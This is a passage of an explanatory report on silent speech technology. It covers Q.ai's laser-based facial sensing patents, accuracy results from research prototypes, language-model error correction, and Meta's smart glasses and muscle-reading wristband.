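The encoder first passes the measurements through convolution layers, which slide small pattern detectors along the signal and shorten it. The inventors suggest using around a hundred of them. The result goes to three layers of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which carry information from one moment to the next. These layers process the signal both forwards and backwards, because information from later in a word can help to identify its beginning. The mouth prepares for sounds before it makes them, so someone saying "stew" begins rounding the lips during the "s".

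The network that picks from a list has one more layer, which gives every word on the list a probability. The network that writes sentences instead uses a decoder, which starts from the encoder's final state and produces one word or speech sound at a time. At each step, the decoder takes in the word it has just produced, represented as 150 numbers, and scores the possible next words. After "turn off the", for instance, it can score "light" higher than a word that moves the cheek in a similar way.

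Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, or coefficients, until it gives high probabilities to the right words. The inventors write the goal as:

max over θ of Σ log P(y_i | x, y*_<i ; θ)

In the formula, x stands for the measurements from the face, y_i for the correct word at position i, y*_<i for the correct words before it, and θ for the coefficients. If the network gives the three correct words in "call my mother" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole sentence is their product, 0.36. Training changes the coefficients to raise this probability across all the sentences in the data. The formula adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities because the product of many small probabilities becomes too small for a computer to handle accurately.

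A known weakness of the method is that the decoder always receives the correct preceding words during training but must rely on its own output in use. If it mistakes "call" for another word, it may choose the next word to fit the mistake.

In the basic version, the earpiece extracts the measurements and sends them to a phone over Bluetooth. The phone runs the network, and a server trains it and sends updated coefficients to the phone. The server also uses a dictionary and a language model, which holds the sounds and grammar of the language. By the time the application appeared, many speech researchers had moved from LSTMs to transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, so Q.ai may well have replaced the network since.

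### Training data and calibration

A network that chooses from a fixed list needs several thousand examples. Transcribing open speech takes far more, and *Speech Transcription from Facial Skin Movements* states that "several thousands of hours" of data were gathered for this. One person recording eight hours every working day would produce about 2,000 hours in a year, so Q.ai would have needed a sizeable group of volunteers or paid speakers. The inventors say the speakers varied in age, sex, ethnicity and physical disability but don't say how many there were.

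The software creates more training data by making altered copies of this data. It sets random moments of the signal to zero, removes random bands of frequencies, clips the highest peaks, adds noise, and slightly speeds up or slows down the signal. A network trained on these copies should work better when a strand of hair briefly blocks the laser or the wearer talks faster than usual.

Faces differ, so the network also has to adapt to each owner. While the person talks normally, the device records the voice and the skin movements together. Ordinary speech recognition turns the voice into text, and the system uses that text as the correct answers for adjusting the network. The system can also change where it aims its laser beams. The owner doesn't have to read a long list of words aloud, and the inventors expect the device to be ready within minutes.

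This shortcut depends on people moving their faces in much the same way when they mouth a word as when they say it aloud, and they may not. Somebody trying to be discreet on a train will probably move less, and people may articulate differently when they can't hear their own voice. The application also allows for silent recordings in the training data, which would help, but these are harder to collect from each user because there is no audio to identify the intended word.

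People with speech disorders may not be able to provide clear speech for calibration. For those whose nerves and muscles still work, the inventors propose adapting a network trained on other speakers. This could help people who now depend on slower ways of communicating, although the application doesn't describe a trial with any of them.

The 2023 application contains no accuracy figure. The inventors presumably measured one, since they describe setting aside part of the data for a final evaluation and rank spots on the face by word error rate. They say only that they found they could reconstruct the words "reliably". The claims in the European patent don't require any level of accuracy.

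### Words that look alike on the skin

Some words are hard to tell apart without sound. "Town" and "down" begin with almost the same tongue movement and differ mainly in the action of the vocal cords, which a silent speaker doesn't use. Better cameras won't fully solve this, because the cheek may move almost identically for both words.

Limiting the list of possible words helps the software identify the right one. In the application's example, the wearer articulates "justice", and the software gives a 50% probability to "justice", 30% to "practice" and 20% to "lattice". If this wearer never uses the word "lattice", the software can drop it. Sharing out its 20% in proportion would raise "justice" to 62.5% and "practice" to 37.5%. The inventors propose adapting the list to the words each person uses and how often they use them. But the device can't recognise a new name or an unusual word until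 somebody adds it to the list.

Context can change the answer altogether. On a phone call, the system would run speech recognition on the other person's voice and use the topic to rule out unlikely words. The inventors don't give a formula, but a common approach is to multiply the probability from the sensor by the probability from the context. Imagine that the caller has just asked where the wearer's doctor works, and that a language model gives "practice" a 90% chance and the other two words 5% each. Assuming that the sensor's figures treat all three words as equally common, the calculation looks like this:

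| Word | From the sensor | From the context | Multiplied | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 50% | 5% | 0.025 | 8% |
| Practice | 30% | 90% | 0.270 | 89% |
| Lattice | 20% | 5% | 0.010 | 3% |

"Practice" wins easily, although "justice" was the better match for the sensor data. If the wearer meant "justice", the context has replaced a correct guess with a wrong one made with high confidence. Stronger language models will make such mistakes more fluent and harder to notice.

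Context often arrives too late for a live phone call. The rest of the sentence might settle the matter, but waiting for it would leave an awkward pause. Q.ai's inventors suggest sending the uncertainty to the listener instead. The software generates all three words as sound, stretches or squeezes them to the same length, and mixes the waveforms in proportion to their probabilities:

mixed sound = 0.5 × "justice" + 0.3 × "practice" + 0.2 × "lattice"

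*Speech detection from facial skin movements* describes mixing the sounds of possible words only when the software can't reach a set level of confidence, which would leave most words clear. When words are mixed, the person at the other end hears a blur and works out the word once the sentence is complete, as people do on a bad phone line. The method can also mix single sounds, so an uncertain "town" or "down" begins with a mixture of "t" and "d".

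The idea is clever, and the example suits it because all three words end in the same sound. If the timing matches, the listener would hear a muddled beginning and a clear ending. The proportions wouldn't come across exactly, though, because a sound's power depends on the square of its amplitude. If the three words start out equally loud and their waves don't happen to line up, "justice" would contribute about 66% of the power, "practice" 24% and "lattice" 11%. Three words spoken over each other might also just sound like noise, and the application doesn't report a listening test.

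An AI assistant needs this trick less. It can wait for the end of the request, choose the most likely sentence, and ask a question if two readings remain plausible. A wrong guess matters more when the assistant is about to send a message or spend money.

### How the design had changed by 2025

Apple may have bought a system quite different from the one in the 2023 application. Q.ai filed a newer application, *Silent speech detection with audio feedback* (2025), on 21 January 2025, a year before the purchase. The newer system still aims a laser at the cheek and uses the same basic neural network approach, but it does much of the work nearer the ear instead of in the phone.

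The main addition is a voice in the wearer's ear that repeats each silently spoken word, with a target delay of under 100 milliseconds and preferably 25. People normally hear themselves speak, and the inventors found that hearing the words made silent speech feel more natural. The voice also lets the wearer check which words the device detected. To shorten the delay, the earpiece can run the neural network itself and play a rough version of the voice, while a phone prepares a better one for the person at the other end of a call.

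This speed is hard to reconcile with the older encoder, which reads the signal both forwards and backwards. The backward pass can't start until the words have ended, so a network that processes whole sentences can't repeat the first word within 100 milliseconds. Q.ai would have needed to process very short pieces of the signal or use a network that relies only on the signal received so far. Either change would give the software less information about later words, which would probably make the instant version less accurate than one that processes whole sentences.

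The new application also splits the work among several devices. One earbud can hold the optical sensor and extract the measurements while the other runs the neural network. The charging case can run the network instead, which keeps both earbuds smaller, cooler and lighter. The case has room for a bigger battery and a faster chip, but its owner would have to keep it within wireless range or let a phone take over. For heavier tasks, the inventors suggest a phone or a cloud server.

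## How accurate silent speech has been in tests and prototypes

Q.ai has published no test results, so any estimate of how well its sensor works has to start from tests of other systems. Researchers have reported accuracy above 90% with electrodes, ultrasound and motion sensors. Depending on the test, a result like that can come from a nearly finished product or from a system that worked for three people in a laboratory.

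Accuracy depends a lot on the size of the vocabulary, since a system with only 12 commands to choose from would get one in 12 right by guessing. It also depends on when researchers made the test recordings, because a sensor never goes back on the face in quite the same place. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *AESSI* that a good score on recordings from the same sitting as the training data doesn't show that a system will work on a later day. A product also has to work for buyers who weren't recorded for the training data.

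### Fixed lists of commands

Most silent speech sensors that would fit into headphones or glasses can recognize only a fixed set of words or phrases. *Whispering Wearables*, by Srivastava, Winters and colleagues, describes QuietSync, a prototype from Microsoft researchers that adds a motion sensor and electrodes to ordinary headphones and glasses. The motion sensor tracks the jaw, and the electrodes pick up muscle activity near the nose and ears. In a test with nine people and 12 commands, it was right 94.2% of the time. The researchers could adapt it to people with different native languages using only five samples, which suggests that a new owner might have to record some examples first. Their published summary gives no separate accuracy figures for new users or for people who have taken the headphones off and put them back on.

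EchoSpeech, the ultrasound glasses with 31 commands, had a word error rate of 4.5%, according to the review by Xu and colleagues. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words said, so EchoSpeech made four or five mistakes per hundred words. The review's table describes the participants as healthy but doesn't give their number. EchoSpeech can decode continuously, but *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that this does not mean it can recognise any word. In demonstrations, the glasses sent recognised commands to a phone over Bluetooth to control apps.

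Ear-worn prototypes perform similarly. The review lists EarCommand, which uses sonar in the ear canal, with a word error rate of 10% on 57 commands. It also lists an ear-worn magnetic sensor that recognised 12 commands with 86.5% accuracy, and labels the data "Sonera Custom". Sonera is apparently the start-up whose assets Apple bought in 2026. If so, somebody has already tried its sensors on silent speech, and the idea that Apple could use them this way is less speculative than press coverage of the deal suggests.

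*Recognizing Hidden-in-the-Ear Private Key for Reliable Silent Speech Interface Using Multi-Task Learning* (2025) describes an ear-worn device that combines ultrasound with a microphone for whispers. Across 11 users, it identified an average of 67.3% of words, with about 90% for eight of them and under 10% for the other three. The researchers blame unclear articulation and the way those three wore the sensor. A company could sell a device that was 67% accurate for everyone as a rough first version, but if it barely worked for a quarter of buyers, many of them would return it.

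The highest accuracy among these studies comes from one of the easier tests. In *Soft Active EMG Interface for Machine Learning-Enabled Silent Speech Recognition*, Kurotaki, Yamakoshi and colleagues (2026) put an electrode on a fingertip, which the user holds near the lips only to give a command. The system identified 30 words with 97.2% accuracy, and one demonstration used four of them to fly a small drone. But only three people took part. The researchers trained the network on a random four-fifths of the recordings and tested it on the rest, so they didn't test it separately on a later day or on a new person.

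For two of the three people, there were only 30 recordings of each word, and slightly altered copies brought the total to 60. The test set contained 12 examples per word, which is a fifth of 60, not of 30, so some of them may have been near-copies of training examples. That would make the result look better than it is.

### Wearing the device again, and new wearers

Accuracy usually drops when somebody takes a sensor off and puts it back on. The electrode neckband in *SilentWear* (Spacone, Frey and colleagues, 2026) recognized only 59.3% of silent commands correctly across separate sessions. Less than ten minutes of new recordings raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points, but few people would spend ten minutes training their earphones every morning.

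AESSI, short for Around Ear Silent Speech Interface, is the strongest evidence that this can be avoided. The device reads signals from 18 electrodes on the skin around both ears and matches them to one of 25 everyday Mandarin sentences, such as "I am hungry and want to eat". Every sentence has six characters, so length is little help in telling them apart. The researchers recorded 24 people in 44 sessions. They set aside the entire last session for each of the six people who had come at least three times, and trained the network on all the other recordings. It then correctly identified 92.24% of the sentences in those last sessions, compared with 4% for guessing.

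Five of the six people came back at least 21 days after their latest recording. An experimenter refitted the electrodes, and each person silently articulated 50 randomly chosen sentences, with no recalibration. The system got 245 of the 250 sentences right (98%). This result is more convincing than most in the field, even with only five people, because the test was live and its settings were fixed in advance.

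Much of the improvement came from the training method. The researchers trained a "teacher" network on complete recordings. They then blanked out parts of each recording and trained a "student" network to produce the same internal description as the teacher, which still received the full recording. The student therefore couldn't rely on one short stretch of time or one band of frequencies, which might look different the next time the person wore the electrodes. Without this step, accuracy on the last sessions was 77.2%.

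Accuracy was considerably lower for new users. When the network had no recordings of a person, it got 68.44% right. One earlier session from that person raised this to 73.62%, and two raised it to 88.58%. Each session took about 40 minutes, so reaching 88.58% took about 80 minutes of recording per user.

Q.ai's hope of calibrating a device within minutes looks ambitious compared with this, but its inventors describe thousands of hours of training data, while AESSI's 44 sessions total about 30 hours, including pauses. AESSI's accuracy for new users rose from 16.62% to 68.44% as the researchers added more recordings of other people. If that trend continues with larger collections, Q.ai's target may be realistic.

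AESSI is still some way from a consumer product. Fitting the electrodes and checking the signal took more than five minutes. The user pressed the space bar to start a three-second recording, after which the system returned one sentence from a fixed list. It can't handle sentences that aren't on the list. The researchers hope to help people whose speech has been affected by a stroke, but all the participants were healthy.

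| System | Sensor | People | Vocabulary | Main result | New users | Worn again later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuietSync | Motion sensor and electrodes | 9 | 12 commands | 94.2% right | – | – |
| EchoSpeech | Ultrasound on glasses | – | 31 commands | 4.5% word error rate | – | – |
| Kurotaki and colleagues | Fingertip electrode | 3 | 30 words | 97.2% right | Not tested | Not tested |
| SilentWear | Electrodes on a neckband | – | Commands | – | – | 59.3% right |
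| AESSI | Electrodes around the ears | 24 | 25 sentences | 92.24% right | 68.44% right | 92.24% right; 98% in the live test |

### What 94% means for a whole sentence

An accuracy that is good enough for single commands can be poor for sentences. Suppose that a system gets each word right 94.2% of the time, and that a mistake in one word doesn't make a mistake in another more or less likely. The chance of getting all ten words of a sentence right is:

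0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55

Almost half of the sentences would contain at least one error. QuietSync's 94.2% is its accuracy on complete commands, so this calculation is only an illustration and doesn't predict that device's performance. The table gives the same calculation for other accuracies and sentence lengths.

| Chance of getting each word right | 5 words, all right | 10 words, all right | 20 words, all right |
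|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 44% | 20% | 4% |
| 94.2% | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A slipped sensor or a mumbled phrase spoils several words at once, so real errors cluster and leave more of the other sentences intact. At 94.2% word accuracy, a ten-word sentence contains 0.58 errors on average. The share of fully correct sentences could be anywhere from 42%, if no sentence had more than one error, to 94.2%, if the errors all fell in completely garbled sentences. It would be about 55% if errors were independent, so the figure for a real device is probably somewhat higher.

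Researchers often treat a word error rate of 15% as the point where silent speech becomes usable. The figure comes from a 2021 study by Pandey, Hasan and Arif on how acceptable people find speech and silent speech input. Below about 15%, people were as willing to use silent speech as if it made no errors. But at 15%, only about one in five ten-word sentences would be entirely correct. People might accept that for a web search, where a wrong word often does no harm, but they would be much less likely to accept it for a message to their boss.

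### Open vocabularies

David Gaddy and Dan Klein of the University of California, Berkeley, created the standard test for open-vocabulary silent speech in 2020. They put eight electrodes on the face and neck of one English speaker and recorded about 19 hours of speech, some spoken aloud and some mouthed silently. The silent recordings had no sound to train a network on, so Gaddy and Klein took the spoken recording of the same sentence, stretched or squeezed it in time to line up with the silent one, and used its sound as the target.

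Madishetty (2026), in *Myovox*, compiled the results that different systems have achieved on the silent recordings:

| Year | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Gaddy and Klein | 68.0% |
| 2021 | Gaddy and Klein, improved | 42.2% |
| 2022 | Gaddy | 28.8% |
| 2024 | MONA LISA | 12.2% |

The first two systems produced an artificial voice, which speech recognition software then transcribed, so part of their error may come from the transcription. Progress has been fast, but all the results are for one person. *A Cross-Modal Approach to Silent Speech with LLM-Enhanced Recognition* (Benster, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest of these systems, which still has the best open-vocabulary result for electrodes in the 2026 review by Xu and colleagues. Some of the system's developers have founded a start-up to sell related technology.

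The same system, using only the electrodes, had a word error rate of 3.7% when the speaker talked aloud. It made more than three times as many errors on silent recordings of the same person. People seem to articulate less clearly when they can't hear themselves. This could be a problem for Q.ai, whose calibration relies on recordings of the owner's normal speech.

Gaddy and Klein's work also seems to have influenced Q.ai's. *From Silent Signals to Natural Language* (Sivasubramaniam, 2025) uses a version of their method that calculates five simple measurements for each short window of the signal, including the mean and the zero-crossing rate, and adds the results of a 16-point Fourier transform. This gives 14 measurements per window for each of eight electrodes. Q.ai's 2023 application also combines five simple measurements with a 16-point transform for a total of 14, though its windows last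 27 milliseconds and Sivasubramaniam's last 31.

Q.ai's method comes from electrodes that took 1,000 readings a second, while most versions of its camera take 200 pictures a second or fewer, which would explain why its measurements work so badly with the slower cameras. The shared method makes the electrode results a natural benchmark for Q.ai, but the two may not be equally accurate, because the brightness of a laser spot is a very different signal from the voltage of a muscle.

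Ultrasound glasses are now nearly as accurate as electrodes. In *Synthesizing Ultrasonic Echo Profiles from Text for Open-Vocabulary Silent Speech Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) achieved a word error rate of 14.9% with sensors on a spectacle frame, compared with 26.3% for an earlier system. Their main problem was a shortage of training data, because someone has to wear the glasses and mouth every sentence. To get more, they made a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice, used it to generate 104 hours of audio from more than 76,000 sentences of film dialogue and subtitles, and trained a second network to turn that audio into imitation ultrasound echoes.

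Training on the imitations first reduced the error rate from 25.9% to 23.6%. Adding 20 sessions that the earlier researchers had discarded because of a faulty microphone lowered it to 22.2%, which is encouraging for a consumer device, whose sensors will sometimes get dirty or fail. Software that corrects the output using knowledge of English reduced the error rate to 17.1%, and combining five separately trained copies of the network reduced it to the final 14.9%.

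The recordings apparently come from a single speaker, so the result doesn't show how well the glasses would work for anyone else. The final version can also only output the 4,789 word forms in its training sentences. By the researchers' count, 242 of the 1,684 different words in the test aren't in that set, so the system can't get those words right. An assistant with this restriction would have trouble with new names, which are common in messages and calendar entries.

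Systems that can't learn from matching audio do much worse. *emg2speech* (2025) reports a 62% word error rate on a large vocabulary for a system trained without voice recordings aligned with the muscle signals. People who have already lost their voices can't make such recordings. This matters less for Apple's customers, most of whom can speak normally during set-up.

Published results for laser speckle are much harder to find. *New wearable uses light and AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes what may be the most similar device, a choker that uses light to read throat movements. The article doesn't establish that the choker uses speckle. The choker worked about as well in 90 decibels of noise as in a normal room, and even while the wearer fired a gas-powered replica rifle. It worked less well when the wearer walked, moved their head or fastened it too loosely. Q.ai's sensor may have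 similar problems.

### How language models repair errors and add new ones

Much of the recent progress comes from language models, which use patterns in which words tend to follow each other rather than information about the face. Benster and colleagues trained ten copies of their network from different random starting points, then gave each copy's best guess to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and asked it to choose the transcription that made the most sense.

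In one example, a copy of the network produced "after breakfast instead forking at aside to walk down towards the common". Other copies produced "instead working a sudden" and "instead of working a decided". One produced the correct version, "instead of working I decided", and the language model selected it. Across the whole test, the full system had a word error rate of 12.2%, compared with 22.2% for a single network without the language model.

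The test probably overstated the language model's ability. The sentences came from *The War of the Worlds* and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. The researchers removed both books from the additional audio they used for training, but GPT-3.5 had almost certainly learned from the text of such famous books, an advantage it would not have with private messages.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 examples from their validation set. This reduced the error rate to 7.3% on another 100 sentences from that set, but the error rate on the final test was 12.2%. Two alternative versions would have scored 8.0% and 9.1% on the final test, but the researchers had committed to their version beforehand and reported 12.2% as their result.

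Language models helped less in some other experiments. In the Cornell study of ultrasound glasses, using a four-billion-parameter language model to choose between candidates cut the error rate by 1.7 percentage points, half as much as a simple word list combined with statistics on short word sequences. Sivasubramaniam reduced the error rate on Gaddy and Klein's data from 36% to 30%, but 3.5 of those six points came from a better speech recogniser and 2.5 from GPT-2, a small, old language model.

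A language model can only choose the right sentence if it is among the recogniser's candidates. Madishetty examined this limit with 31 electrodes on the face of one person speaking aloud. The recogniser's first choice had a word error rate of 23.26%, which a language model reduced to 18.53%. Always choosing the best candidate would have reduced it to 9.30%.

About half of the remaining errors are beyond any language model because the right words are missing from the candidates. Madishetty concludes that this is true of all of them, but the difference between 18.53% and 9.30% comes from cases where the list contained a better sentence and the model didn't choose it. A stronger model, or one given what the speaker had said earlier, might recover some of these. Fixing the errors where the right words are missing would need a better signal from the face.

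Some systems let the language model write its own sentence instead of choosing one. The model can then supply a word the recogniser missed, but it can also make one up. Xu and colleagues warn that when the signal is poor, the model may produce a grammatically perfect sentence that has nothing to do with what the person meant. Sivasubramaniam tried to prevent this by discarding corrections in which the model had less than 70% confidence, which helps only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong.

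Word error rate counts every wrong word equally, even one that reverses the meaning of a sentence. If someone mouths "I can't meet you at six" and the sensor misses the end of "can't", the result is "I can meet you at six". That is equally good English, so the language model would have little basis for correcting it. The mistake counts as one word in six, the same as confusing "at" with "by". Obvious nonsense would prompt the user to try again, but this error is easier to miss. Q.ai's idea of repeating each word in the wearer's ear would give them a chance to notice it.

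Running all this software on an earbud would also be difficult. Benster and colleagues note that using ten networks takes ten times as much computing, which makes live use difficult. Apple could run the networks on a phone, or train one network to imitate the ten, probably with some loss of accuracy.

### AlterEgo, Subvocal and Tacit

AlterEgo is one of several start-ups trying to sell silent speech before Apple does. Its reported accuracy of 92% comes from the MIT research prototype, which used electrodes, and covers only digits. If errors were independent, the prototype would get all ten digits of a phone number right about 43% of the time. Rekimoto and colleagues class the prototype as a system for commands rather than free speech, so the 92% gives little idea of how well the company's product would handle a conversation.

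Subvocal is developing glasses and claims a speed of 200 words a minute, faster than the average of about 163 for the speaker in Liu and colleagues' recordings. At that speed, the 14.9% error rate of the Cornell glasses would mean about 30 errors a minute.

Tacit has raised $93.5 million for headphones that sense speech with radio waves. It plans to charge $499 and start shipping in the United States in autumn 2027. The most similar system in Xu and colleagues' review is mSilent, which uses radar and had a word error rate of 9.5% on 1,000 sentences. Tacit's headphones would have to read the mouth from the side of the head, which could raise the error rate.

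Tacit had earlier tried electrodes on the face but abandoned them. The research suggests plausible reasons: the electrodes must touch the skin, SilentWear's accuracy was low across separate sessions, and AESSI needed an experimenter to fit its electrodes. Few people would pay $499 for headphones that take five minutes to put on. Radio removes the need for skin contact, but headphones still sit slightly differently each time, so Tacit will have to show that its system works on later days without retraining.

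## Meta: smart glasses on sale and a wristband that reads muscles

Silent speech start-ups are still preparing their first products, but since September 2025 Meta has sold glasses that people can control without speaking. The Meta Ray-Ban Display comes with a wristband that detects finger movements from muscle signals. Most people who buy Meta's glasses choose cheaper models without a display or wristband.

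### The glasses and their prices

Meta develops its glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the Franco-Italian company that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. It markets the ordinary Ray-Ban Meta as a hands-free camera, AI assistant, translator and open-ear audio player. Audio is the most used feature, according to 24matins' *EssilorLuxottica et Meta continuent de développer la catégorie des lunettes IA* (2026), a joint press release from the two companies. Many owners may therefore use their AI glasses mainly as headphones, which Apple already sells.

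The Display model adds a small screen in the lens. Thurrott's *Meta Announces New Ray-Ban Display AI Glasses With Neural Band* reports that the wearer can send messages, make video calls, take photos, follow walking directions and control music with small finger movements, though the glasses need a phone. Meta set the starting price at $799, including the wristband, and planned to start selling the glasses in Canada, France, Italy and the UK in early 2026. They were on sale in Canada and the UK by late September, but pre-orders in France and Italy were only just opening.

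| Model | Announced | Starting price | Display | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2) | September 2025 | $379 | No | Yes |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | September 2025 | $799 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta Glasses | June 2026 | $299 | No | Yes |
| Meta Adventurer, new version | September 2026 | $249 | No | Yes |
| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | September 2026 | $449 | No | Yes |
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | September 2026 | – | No | No |

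In March 2026, Meta released Ray-Ban styles designed for prescription lenses. In June it released $299 glasses with almost the same hardware but without the Ray-Ban name, according to it-daily's *Smart Glasses Without Ray-Ban Branding*. They were also the first glasses Meta launched with Muse Spark, its newer AI model, powering the assistant (Meta, 2026).

The third-generation Ray-Ban Meta costs $70 more than the second did at launch. It has a slimmer frame and a nine-hour battery but keeps the same 12-megapixel camera (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet*). The audio model weighs 43 grams and has no camera.

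Meta is also bringing Muse, an agent that carries out tasks, to all of these glasses, though only in the United States. Ubergizmo's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) describes a separate handheld device for it, the Muse Charm, which is about the size of an Apple Watch. An agent that can send messages and handle errands needs more detailed instructions than a music player, and people may not want to say them aloud in public.

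### Sales and market share

Meta leads the market by a wide margin, though the researchers who measure it count different things. According to Counterpoint figures reported by Horne, Meta had 94% of the market for AI glasses without a display in the first half of 2026. Among glasses with a display, the Chinese company Rokid led with 41%, and Meta had 37%. Since 96% of all AI glasses had no display, Meta's share of the whole market works out at about 92%.

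Omdia, another research firm, counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped in the same six months and put Meta's share above 80%, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1, Meta takes 80%*. The two firms' figures probably differ because they count different products as AI glasses.

IDC uses the broadest definition, which includes virtual reality headsets. It counted 7.114 million devices in the first half, 70.5% more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Its growth figure is lower than Counterpoint's 263% partly because headset shipments are shrinking.

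Growth is slowing even when headsets are excluded. *Smart Glasses Surge* (Ubrani, 2026) reported a 167% increase in smart glasses for the first quarter. IDC's second-quarter figures for glasses with and without displays together imply growth of about 57%, although the two categories may not match exactly.

Much of the weakness was in China. Shipments of audio and camera glasses there fell by 35.4% to 332,000 in the second quarter, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). Worldwide shipments rose by 54%, so shipments outside China nearly doubled.

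Meta's position is weaker in devices with screens. Its share of a market that includes headsets and display glasses fell from 61.2% to 45.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026). Over the same period, shipments of mixed reality headsets, which overlay digital images on a view of the room, fell by 22.3%. A newcomer therefore has more room here than the 94% figure suggests, but the market is much smaller.

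The companies' own statements are less precise. When Meta launched the prescription styles, it said that it had sold "millions of units" and that sales had more than tripled in a year. In October 2026, EssilorLuxottica reported its wearables revenue separately for the first time. It rose 20% in the third quarter after adjusting for exchange rates, but the figure also includes Nuance Audio, a line of hearing devices, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026).

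Sales of the Meta glasses grew more slowly than earlier in the year, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story. Some buyers may have been waiting for the models Meta announced in late September, so the fourth quarter will be a better test of demand. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, thought EssilorLuxottica had reason to be cautious about that quarter because Google planned to launch glasses by the end of the year.

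Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes the glasses, had an operating loss of about $19 billion in 2025, after nearly $18 billion in 2024. The 2025 loss is more than nine times the highest price reported for Q.ai. Reality Labs also makes Quest headsets and virtual worlds, so Meta's lead in glasses cost less than these totals, but Meta doesn't publish a separate result for glasses.

### How the wristband reads muscles

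Many of the muscles that move the fingers are in the forearm. To move a finger, the brain sends a signal through nerves to those muscles, whose fibres produce small voltages as they contract. Electrodes on the wrist can pick up these voltages even when the finger hardly moves. This method is called electromyography, and AlterEgo uses it on the face.

The work began at CTRL-labs, a New York start-up that Meta, then called Facebook, bought in 2019. The wristband reads signals on their way to the hand, and the wearer has to make a gesture or at least begin one. Ynetnews's article on Q.ai wrongly called the purchase recent and described its goal as letting people give commands through thought or internal speech.

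Six years passed between Meta's purchase of CTRL-labs and the first wristband in shops, two years longer than between Apple's purchase of PrimeSense and the release of Face ID. If Q.ai's technology also took six years, it would reach customers in early 2032. CTRL-labs is arguably a closer precedent than PrimeSense, because its sensor also had to interpret weak signals from the body that vary from person to person.

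*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes the research version of the wristband. It has 48 metal pins that press against the skin without gel. Some pins work in pairs to form 16 channels, each measuring the voltage between two points 2,000 times a second. The remaining pins reduce interference. The band streams its data over Bluetooth and runs for more than four hours. The retail version lasts up to 18 hours, so the two differ, and the study's results may not apply exactly to the product.

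The network that recognises gestures combines convolutional and LSTM layers, like the one in Q.ai's 2023 application. For handwriting, the researchers used a conformer, a newer type of network that can weigh information from a longer stretch of signal.

At first, the signals seemed to vary too much for a mass-market product. The researchers trained a separate network for each of 100 people, but a network trained on one person worked badly on others. The same gesture made by two people could produce signals as different as those from two different gestures. Even one person's signal changed when they put the band back on in a slightly different place.

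Meta's solution was to collect far more data. Depending on the task, between 162 and 6,627 people wore the band while following instructions on a screen, and they took it off and moved it slightly between sessions. The error rate fell predictably as the number of people grew. For handwriting, the researchers fitted this formula:

E = 2.1 + 26.1 × N^(−0.36) + 3.6 × D^(−4.04)

E is the percentage of characters the system gets wrong for people who aren't in the training data, N is the number of people in the training data, in hundreds, and D is the size of the network, in millions of parameters. For the largest network, which has 60.2 million parameters, the last term is practically zero. The formula gives an error rate of about 28% with 100 people, 18% with 400 and 8% with 6,527. Reaching 5% would take about 45,000 people if the trend continued that far, so each further improvement requires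 data from many more people than the last.

The formula suggests that Q.ai would need training data from many people. AESSI, the silent speech device with electrodes around the ears, correctly identified 68.44% of sentences from new users after training on a couple of dozen people. Meta's handwriting network made errors on over 40% of characters when trained on only 25 people. Silent speech may not improve at the same rate, but Meta's results show that a sensor that at first works poorly for new users can become usable if a company pays enough people to wear it.

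The researchers then tested the wristband live on people with no meaningful experience of it. None recorded calibration data, though a supervisor coached them during practice and sometimes afterwards. All completed every task, but more slowly than people using ordinary devices.

| Task | People | Wristband | Ordinary device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor to a target | 17 | 1.51 seconds | 0.68 seconds with a trackpad |
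| Making gestures | 24 | 0.88 a second | 1.45 a second with a game controller |
| Writing text | 20 | 20.9 words a minute | 36 words a minute on a phone keyboard |

In the gesture test, the system detected the right action 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the gesture. Some errors came from people making the wrong gesture, which also happened with the game controller. In the writing test, participants held their fingers together as if gripping a pen, and the text had four or five wrong characters in every hundred. They wrote about a sixth slower than other people who wrote similar phrases with a bare finger, at 25.1 words a minute.

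Calibrating the network with twenty minutes of recordings from a new user reduced handwriting errors by 16%, even when it had already been trained on data from 6,400 people. The people it had worked worst for gained the most. An optional calibration session might therefore be enough for silent speech too, since most buyers could skip it and the few for whom the device worked poorly could use it.

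### Wristband or silent speech

For short commands, the wristband already does most of what silent speech is meant to do. A wearer can skip a song, accept a call or choose a ready-made reply without making a sound or moving their lips. People nearby are less likely to notice a finger pinch than a mouthed sentence, and a camera pointed at the face can't capture it.

The wristband is slow for longer requests. At 20.9 words a minute, writing a ten-word message takes about 29 seconds. The speaker in Liu and colleagues' recordings for the Cornell ultrasound glasses averaged 163 words a minute, and at that speed ten words take less than four seconds. Silent speech would still be much faster even if errors made the user repeat every sentence once. The wristband also needs a free hand, so it is less useful to somebody carrying shopping or holding a pole on the bus.

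A product could combine silent speech with a muscle-reading wristband. The wearer might mouth a message, check it on the display for errors such as "can" for "can't", and pinch to send it. Apple already sells the Apple Watch, but it doesn't have electrodes like those in Meta's band.

Price and convenience favour silent speech if it works. Meta's customers have to buy, charge and wear a wristband as well as the glasses, and the cheapest pair sold with the wristband costs more than three times as much as the cheapest pair without it. A silent-speech sensor built into an earbud or a spectacle frame would not require a second device.

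### Meta's own plans for silent speech

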